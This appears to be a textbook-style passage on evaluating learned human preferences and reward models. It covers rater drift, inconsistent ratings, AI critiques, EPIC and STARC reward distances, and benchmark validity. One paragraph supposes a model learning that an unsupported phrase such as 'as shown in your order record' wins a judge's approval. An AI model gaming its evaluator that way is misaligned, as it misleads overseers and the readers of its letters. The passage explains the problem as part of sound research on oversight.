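The most direct way to look for drift is to have people judge the same thing again. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in their own fields, then a second set of seven after a median of 23 days. In each set, a language model had written six of the ideas, and the seventh was a control based on a published paper, which was the same in both rounds. Participants rated each idea's overall quality from 0 to 10 and also scored it on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity.

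The control's average rating rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average may not have changed at all. This is weaker evidence of drift than the paper's title suggests. There is clearer evidence that individual ratings were unstable. By the paper's estimate, one person's rating of one idea would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be 95% confident that the change was more than noise. The importance people gave to each of the eight qualities didn't change significantly between rounds.

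Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted an automatic evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI-written ideas from the same pool. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, which would normally count as a success. The researchers then corrected for drift:

corrected gain = change in ratings of the AI's ideas − change in rating of the control

They calculated this for each person and averaged the results. The corrected gain was −0.156 points, with a 95% interval from −0.766 to 0.454. On average, nearly half of the ideas in the second set were also in the first, but leaving out the repeated ones gave a similar result. The raw gain of 0.57 fell to 0.12, which was not significant.

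The apparent benefit of fitting the evaluator therefore disappeared, but the interval includes a real gain larger than the original 0.29. Each person's correction depended on two noisy ratings of a single idea. It also assumed that people's standards for AI-written ideas had shifted as much as their standards for the published idea, which they rated much higher. The study is a good reason to include a control when judging whether a system has improved, but it doesn't show that fitting a system to past ratings is useless.

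One editor would need many repeated letters as controls. If her ratings were as noisy as these researchers' and the errors were independent, averaging over n repeated letters would divide the 4.4 points by √n, so detecting an average shift of 0.44 would take about 100. She might need fewer when judging whether a date has support, because those judgements are probably more consistent than ratings of research ideas.

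### Answers without a preference behind them

Repeated judgements can also show that a person never had a standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on human feedback has concentrated on how to combine people's answers and neglected whether those answers express preferences. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, giving answers known as non-attitudes. At other times, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

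Suppose the editor has no preference between "Kind regards" and "Best wishes", but the system makes her choose. Three arbitrary choices will all agree one time in four, and a learner with little data could mistake that for a preference. More comparisons would correct this mistake, but they wouldn't correct a mistake with a systematic cause. If she tends to pick the draft on the left when she doesn't care, and the system always puts the shorter draft there, more comparisons will strengthen the false conclusion that she likes short letters.

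Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two collections of ratings on scales of roughly 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Across the PluriHarms requests that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

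They also classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given very different scores to an identical exchange, and judged 25 of them, or 57%, to be non-attitudes. The researchers had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% doesn't apply to ratings in general. They relied on the content of the exchanges to classify the cases. An unstable rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people little to have a view about, while an unstable rating of a reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model counted as a constructed preference. The percentage therefore depends partly on how many of the exchanges were greetings.

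In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, so inconsistency did not just add random noise. With small groups of raters, removing the inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models. It could also favour severe raters, because someone who scores every request at 100 is perfectly consistent.

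They propose four kinds of check. Applied to the editor, these might be:

| Check | Example | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item later | The same letter, three weeks on | She had no settled view, or has changed it |
| Reword it | "Arrives on 14 March" and "will be with you on 14 March" | The wording influenced her |
| Reverse the order | The same two drafts, with left and right swapped | The position influenced her |
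| Try another item under the same standard | An invented date and an invented price | She may not have one standard that covers both |

One objection is that existing models of choice already allow for inconsistency. A person who picks draft A over draft B three times in four has a weak preference for A, and a learner can reasonably use it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences but reply that the other cases need different treatment. If the editor has no view on sign-offs, the system should ignore her choices between them. If the screen layout influences her choices, someone should fix the layout.

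The checks can't detect when a person consistently answers a different question from the one the designer meant. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. The editor could read "Is this letter acceptable?" as a question about tone and judge every letter on that basis.

### Errors that the judge cannot see

An editor who understands the question and answers consistently can still approve something she would reject if she knew more. Suppose a draft gives a delivery date and adds "as shown in your order record". She assumes the model checked the record, but the record contains no date. She may approve the draft every time, in any wording and in either position, although it breaks her own rule.

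Training on her judgements can make such errors a larger share of those that remain. Suppose 100 drafts contain 10 obvious unsupported claims, of which she catches 95%, and 10 well-disguised ones, of which she catches 30%. She misses 7.5 of the 20 on average, or 38%. If training on her corrections reduces the obvious claims to 1 and the disguised ones to 8, she misses about 5.7 of the remaining 9, or 63%. The letters have improved, but her approval is now weaker evidence that any particular unsupported claim is absent. The outcome is worse if training also teaches the model that writing "as shown in your order record" gets letters approved.

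One remedy is to have a model point out flaws to the person judging. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes language models trained to do this for summaries. People who saw eight critiques with each summary found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries than people who saw none. In summaries that humans had written to be subtly misleading, the critiques raised the share of readers who spotted the intended flaw from 27% to 45%.

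Current models are far more capable than those of 2022, so these figures are a poor guide to how much critiques would help now. But the study also found that the models were better at recognising that their own answers were flawed than at writing a critique that explained the flaw. This gap didn't appear to shrink as the models got larger, so better models might still have it. The task was also fairly easy, since people could evaluate a summary in about ten minutes without help.

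Critiques can also influence the very standard that someone is trying to learn from the editor. If she reads that "the order record contains no date", she can apply her own rule to that fact. But "the greeting is too casual" suggests a criterion that she may adopt, as the dietitians' new criteria show how readily people build their standards from what is in front of them. It would therefore help to record her verdict before and after she reads the critique, and to ask the model for checkable facts instead of opinions.

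### Feedback about how to read feedback

If any judgement may be mistaken, so may the learner's assumptions about how to interpret judgements. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of AI alignment, bases a research agenda on this idea in *Learning Normativity*. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in the sense people intend when they say "should". His main example is language. Native speakers make mistakes, can't state all the rules of their grammar, and sometimes disagree about usage, so they don't provide a perfect definition of correct English. Children still learn it from them, and usually learn to recognise mistakes as mistakes.

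Demski wants machines that can learn in the same way, without treating any one kind of feedback as final. People should be able to say how sure they are of a judgement, and the system should be able to reinterpret that judgement later. They should also be able to correct the system at every level, including how it learns. The editor might say:

| What she corrects | What she says |
|---|---|
| An output | "This letter is wrong." |
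| The standard | "It's wrong because nothing supports the date." |
| How the system reads her judgements | "Ignore what I passed on Friday. I was rushing." |
| How it learns to read them | "Don't assume I'm rushing whenever I'm quick." |

Reinterpreting old labels can greatly change what a learner concludes. Suppose the learner is comparing two rules that disagree about three letters, and the editor's labels on all three favour the same rule. If each label has a 90% chance of matching her real standard, each multiplies the odds in favour of that rule by 9, and together they multiply the odds by 729. If she later explains that she was rushing, and the chance was only 60%, together they multiply the odds by about 3.4. The learner can make this correction only if it kept the labels as well as its conclusion.

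Her comment also tells the learner that Friday was a lapse and not a separate standard, which her behaviour alone couldn't show.

*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* presents these requirements partly as a way to recover from human error. People usually specify an aim as a rough guide to where good outcomes lie, but the system takes it as exact. Having the system learn how to learn the aim moves the same problem up a level, because someone still has to specify how that learning works. Demski therefore wants every level to be open to correction. He also wants the system to generalise when people correct its reasoning, since nobody could approve every line of thought by hand.

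No existing system meets all these requirements. Demski's first attempt used quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options in a trusted set instead of always taking the one with the highest score. This limits the damage if the score is wrong. He applied the idea repeatedly, so that quantilizers also selected the scores and the trusted sets. But *Recursive Quantilizers II* acknowledges that the first version had no way to reinterpret feedback, and that corrections to the system's reasoning could not reach every part of it.

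Some readers of the agenda doubted that people can give good general advice about learning. The editor may be right that the system should ignore her Friday approvals, but "ignore quick decisions" could be bad advice when the error is an invented price, which she may spot in two seconds. People thinking in the abstract often overlook considerations that would be obvious in a particular case.

The reply is that there may be fewer ideas to choose between at higher levels, so a system could learn them from less or noisier feedback. A general lesson, such as giving less weight to judgements made in a hurry, might also apply at several levels at once. But there are, if anything, more possible ways to learn than possible standards. The higher levels may look simpler only because people can't tell the options apart. The reply also depends on people being able to give some good advice at those levels,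 which is the point in dispute.

This disagreement may matter less for the editor than for the theory. She can usefully comment on how to read her edits without having to say how the system should learn about learning, and the system can test her advice on particular letters before applying it generally.

### Keeping earlier judgements open to revision

The easiest precaution is to repeat items. If the editor reviews 100 letters a week, five could be letters she judged at least three weeks earlier, unmarked and mixed in with the rest. The repeats should include clear errors, clear passes and borderline cases, because a changed verdict on an obviously invented price means something different from a changed verdict on "soon". Collecting 100 repeats would take 20 weeks at this rate, so she would notice a large change long before a small one.

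Each written criterion should have a date, and each correction should be stored with the version of the criteria in force at the time. Letting corrections count for less as they age, instead, can almost erase a rule that the editor still holds. With a half-life of 30 days, a correction from six months ago has only about 1/64 of its original weight. If she struck out a promised refund then and hasn't seen another since, the learner will give almost no weight to her rule against such promises.

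When a criterion changes, someone has to decide which old judgements to revisit. If the editor changes her mind about "soon", she needs to regrade only those of the 400 letters that contain it or something like it. She should also say why her verdict is different. If she misread the letter the first time, the new verdict replaces the old one. If she has adopted a stricter standard, both verdicts were right when she gave them, but only the new one should train the current system. If the warehouse has started guaranteeing delivery within a week, "soon" is now a supported claim, and her rule against unsupported claims hasn't changed.

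The system can do none of this if it keeps only what it concluded from her corrections. It should also store the drafts, her edits and, where practical, what she could see when she made them. The same applies to the robot arm in the earlier example, where two pushes raised the penalty for coming close to the laptop from 0 to 0.8. If the user says that he bumped into the arm the second time, the arm can return the penalty to 0.4, provided it stored both pushes. If it stored only the 0.8, he would have to push the arm towards his laptop to lower the penalty.

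## Testing whether the learned criterion is the person's

If a system keeps the editor's letters and verdicts, it can set some aside before training and test itself on them later. But a rule against delivery dates may predict most of her verdicts just as well as her real rule does. The test therefore has to include letters on which the two rules give different verdicts, and someone usually has to write those deliberately.

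### A test for each part of the criterion

| Part | What to compare | For the editor | For the robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Pairs that differ only in the suspected cause | The same letter, with and without a confirmed date in the order record | The same path, with and without the laptop on the table |
| Limit | Cases just inside and just outside it | An excellent letter with no unsupported claims, then with one small one | Paths 22 and 18 centimetres from the laptop |
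| Scope | New topics and situations | Refunds, warranties, letters to suppliers | An empty cup, a mug with a lid |
| Seriousness | The learned order of faults and the person's own | An invented price and a wordy greeting | A cup over the laptop and a tilted cup |

Changing one property of a text without changing others is hard. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to create pairs of answers that differed only in how well they suited the person asking. They used 2,830 questions from different people, each with a rubric for what that person wanted. A language model wrote one answer to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid satisfying it. Human raters scored the first answers at 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the rubric, and the second at 1.4 to 1.5. However, the second answers also scored 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so personal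 fit was not the only difference, although the paper claims it was.

The best reward model picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, without any information about the person. Ma and colleagues attribute its success to overlap between personal rubrics and what people generally prefer. The editor's test therefore needs a baseline from a model that has never seen her corrections. If that model scores 75% and the model trained on them scores 78%, her corrections have added only three percentage points.

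Errors planted for a test may also be too easy to catch. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models had more difficulty with factual errors that language models made unprompted than with errors the language models had been told to make. Some of the editor's test letters should therefore be real drafts.

To find the closest distance he accepts, the user can watch the arm pass his laptop at different distances. If he accepts 40 centimetres and rejects 10, testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time narrows his limit to within 2 centimetres in four trials. One careless answer would make the search continue in the wrong half of the range, so he should judge the last few distances more than once.

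A reward model can score every bad letter below every good one and still leave too small a gap between them. One part of RewardBench 2 tests this with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right ones. Suppose three letters the editor would send score 2.0, 1.7 and 1.5, and a letter with an invented claim scores 1.3. The order is correct, but the letter that breaks her rule scores only 0.2 below the nearest acceptable one, while the acceptable letters, which differ only in taste, are up to 0.5 apart.

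Keeping whole topics out of training helps test scope, because letters held out at random will mostly resemble the training letters. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* why familiar situations can hide a mistake. Suppose the user likes the route around his laptop best, then a route over some old newspapers, and the route over the laptop least. A learner that has the last two in the wrong order will still go around the laptop, but if a chair blocks that route, it will go over the laptop instead of the newspapers.

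To test how well a learner judges seriousness, the editor can rank five faults from worst to mildest: an invented price, an invented date, an unanswered question, a curt tone and a wordy greeting. A learner that judged seriousness by the length of her edits might put the greeting first and leave the others in order. It would agree with her on six of the ten possible pairs, but Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, would be zero.

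### When most letters are fine

Suppose 20 of 200 held-out letters contain errors. The model flags 25 letters and is right about 15 of them.

| | Contains an error | Fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 170 | 175 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The model is right about 185 of the 200 letters, so its accuracy is 92.5%. A model that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate but find no errors. Precision, the share of flagged letters that really contain errors, is 15 ÷ 25, or 60%. Recall, the share of letters with errors that the model flags, is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. The editor needs both figures because the model would let five bad letters go out and she would waste time checking ten good ones.

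These figures depend on which class counts as positive. Rho and Lee, whose method lets people reject every output, count acceptable outputs as positive. An output the person chooses becomes one positive example, and if the person rejects every output, each becomes a negative example. By this convention, the model's precision on the editor's letters is 170 ÷ 175, or 97%. The warning sign is its false positive rate, since it accepts 25% of the bad letters.

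A test set with equal numbers of good and bad letters would also overstate the model's precision. With 100 of each and the same rates of success, the model would flag 75 bad letters and about 6 good ones, for a precision of 93%. Such a set works well for measuring recall, but precision has to be recalculated for the rate at which errors occur in practice.

Twenty errors are also too few for a precise estimate. If the model finds 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 53% to 89%.

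### How well the editor agrees with herself

Whether 75% is a good recall depends partly on how consistent the editor is. Suppose she grades the same 200 letters again without seeing her first verdicts, and marks as errors 16 of the original 20 and 4 that she had passed. If we treat her second grading as a prediction of her first, its accuracy is 96%, and its precision and recall are both 80%. The model's recall is close to hers, but its precision of 60% is much lower.

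Her accuracy of 96% needs the same caution as the model's, because someone who marked a random tenth of the letters each time would still agree with herself on about 82% of them.

Self-agreement gives a practical ceiling, but a model can legitimately exceed it. Suppose the editor has a settled standard, and each verdict departs from it one time in ten, independently. Her two gradings will agree with probability

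0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A model that had learned her standard perfectly would agree with either grading 90% of the time, because only her slips would cause disagreements. A model that reliably reached 95% would also have to predict some of her slips, such as letters she approves in a hurry on Fridays.

If she regrades too soon, she may remember her first verdicts, and if she waits too long, her standard may have changed. Where the two gradings differ, she can look again and decide which verdict stands, which gives better labels for the test. This doesn't catch errors she misses both times, because the two gradings agree on them, so someone should also check a sample of the letters against the company's records.

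### Comparing a learned reward with a known one

In a simulation, researchers know the true reward and can compare a learned one with it directly. But subtracting one reward's values from the other's is misleading, because rewards with different values can produce the same behaviour. In the earlier cabinet-and-table errand, for example, a potential-shaped version of the reward produces the same behaviour as the original. The comparison table also includes an opposite reward, which gives a penalty when the cup is on the table.

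| Movement | Original | Shaped | Opposite | Original and shaped, converted | Opposite, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the cabinet | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| Cabinet to table | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Stays on the table | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.625 | −0.625 |
| Table to cabinet | 0 | −4 | 0 | −0.625 | 0.625 |

The straight-line distance between the original and shaped rewards is √(2² + 2² + 4²), or 4.9. The distance between the original and its opposite is only 2, although a robot with the opposite reward would keep the coffee in the cabinet.

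Gleave and colleagues correct this with EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It converts each reward as follows, where γ is the discount factor, here 0.5:

converted reward = reward + γ × average reward from the state after − average reward from the state before − γ × average reward overall

In the original reward, movements from the cabinet average 0, movements from the table average 0.5, and all movements average 0.25. Moving the cup from cabinet to table therefore becomes 0 + 0.25 − 0 − 0.125 = 0.125. The conversion removes potential shaping, so the original and shaped rewards end up with the same four numbers. EPIC then calculates

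distance = √((1 − correlation of the converted rewards) ÷ 2)

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every reward doesn't change it. The shaped reward is at distance 0 from the original, and the opposite reward is at distance 1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards limits regret, the true reward a robot loses by following the best policy for the learned reward. The guarantee extends to untested environments, provided the movements used to calculate the distance cover those the robot will make.

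They demonstrated the danger with a reward that matched the true one except near a remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. Measured on random movements, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from comparisons. Yet policies trained on it averaged −30.4 under the true reward, while policies trained on the reward from comparisons averaged −5.57. When the researchers mixed expert movements with random ones, the bad reward's distance rose to 0.397 and the other's fell to 0.057, which correctly ranked the bad reward as worse.

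*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out another weakness of EPIC. Its averages can include movements unlike any in the training data, and a learned reward may be inaccurate for those movements.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that also ignore S′-redistribution, the change that made a penalty for spills equivalent to a penalty for crossings with the open mug. A lid on the mug breaks that equivalence, so STARC distances depend on the environment, which EPIC was designed to avoid.

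A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's guarantee is instead relative to the size of the reward values, which can be huge even when the choice of policy hardly matters.

Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. In a larger simulated environment, however, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of zero. The estimate for an opposite reward was 1.71, so the estimates were still useful for ranking rewards.

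Neither measure can test a reward learned from the editor, because she has no table of true rewards to compare it with. Inferring these rewards from her behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate argue that no simple model fully captures how people's preferences lead to their behaviour, and two rewards inferred with the same wrong model could be at distance zero from each other and both be wrong.

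Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and trusting larger groups more. As with ensembles of reward models, this works only if the methods make different mistakes.

Adding a constant to every reward also leaves both measures unchanged, just as it leaves comparisons unchanged, so even a distance of zero would not show that a learner had found the editor's threshold.

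### Whether a good test score predicts a good policy

Most benchmarks for reward models count how often a model scores the better answer higher. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) had also found that models with higher scores tended to make better choices in mathematics and code.

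Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models and measured average scores on nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own line of models, with similar training prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak ones from the same line | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
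| Two from the same line, with different training prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different fine-tuned model | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very poor reward models but helped little in choosing among the rest. In the first group, the reward model with the highest benchmark score produced a policy that scored 59.8, and the one with the lowest produced a policy that scored 60.2. The three highest-scoring reward models overall barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and recommend copying a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

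Results for personal preferences are weaker. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by their benchmark scores and by the policies they produced. The rank correlation was 0.26 for choosing the best of 16 answers and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Both correlations were higher than those of two earlier benchmarks, and measures that emphasise the top of the ranking gave better results. But with only six models, a random order would give a correlation of at least 0.37 about one time in four. This is too little evidence for the paper's claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

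Accuracy may be a poor predictor of the trained model's performance partly because it counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some wrong rankings do no harm in training and a few even help. The paper's measures, which account for this harm, usually predicted performance better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly. Over-optimisation can also make a policy perform badly even when its reward model tested well.

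The editor should therefore grade letters from the trained policy as well. Bad letters could mean that the learned reward is wrong or that training failed to optimise it. Good letters show only that the policy works on the kinds of request she tried.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is high, but the model misses many errors | Errors are rare, and the model passes nearly everything |
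| It flags confirmed delivery dates | It learned "dates" instead of "unsupported claims" |
| It is right about deliveries but wrong about refunds | The training letters covered too few topics |
| It ranks a wordy greeting above an invented price | It judged seriousness by the length of edits |
| A model that never saw her corrections does as well | The test measures general quality |
| She often disagrees with her own earlier verdicts | The case is borderline, she was careless or her standard changed |
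| The reward model tests well, but the policy writes bad letters | Over-optimisation, or a reward model poorly matched to the policy |

Some mistakes that suggest a model has learned the wrong rule have other causes, which are worth checking first. For example, a model that flags confirmed dates may have learned the right rule but have no access to the order record, in which case more corrections won't help.
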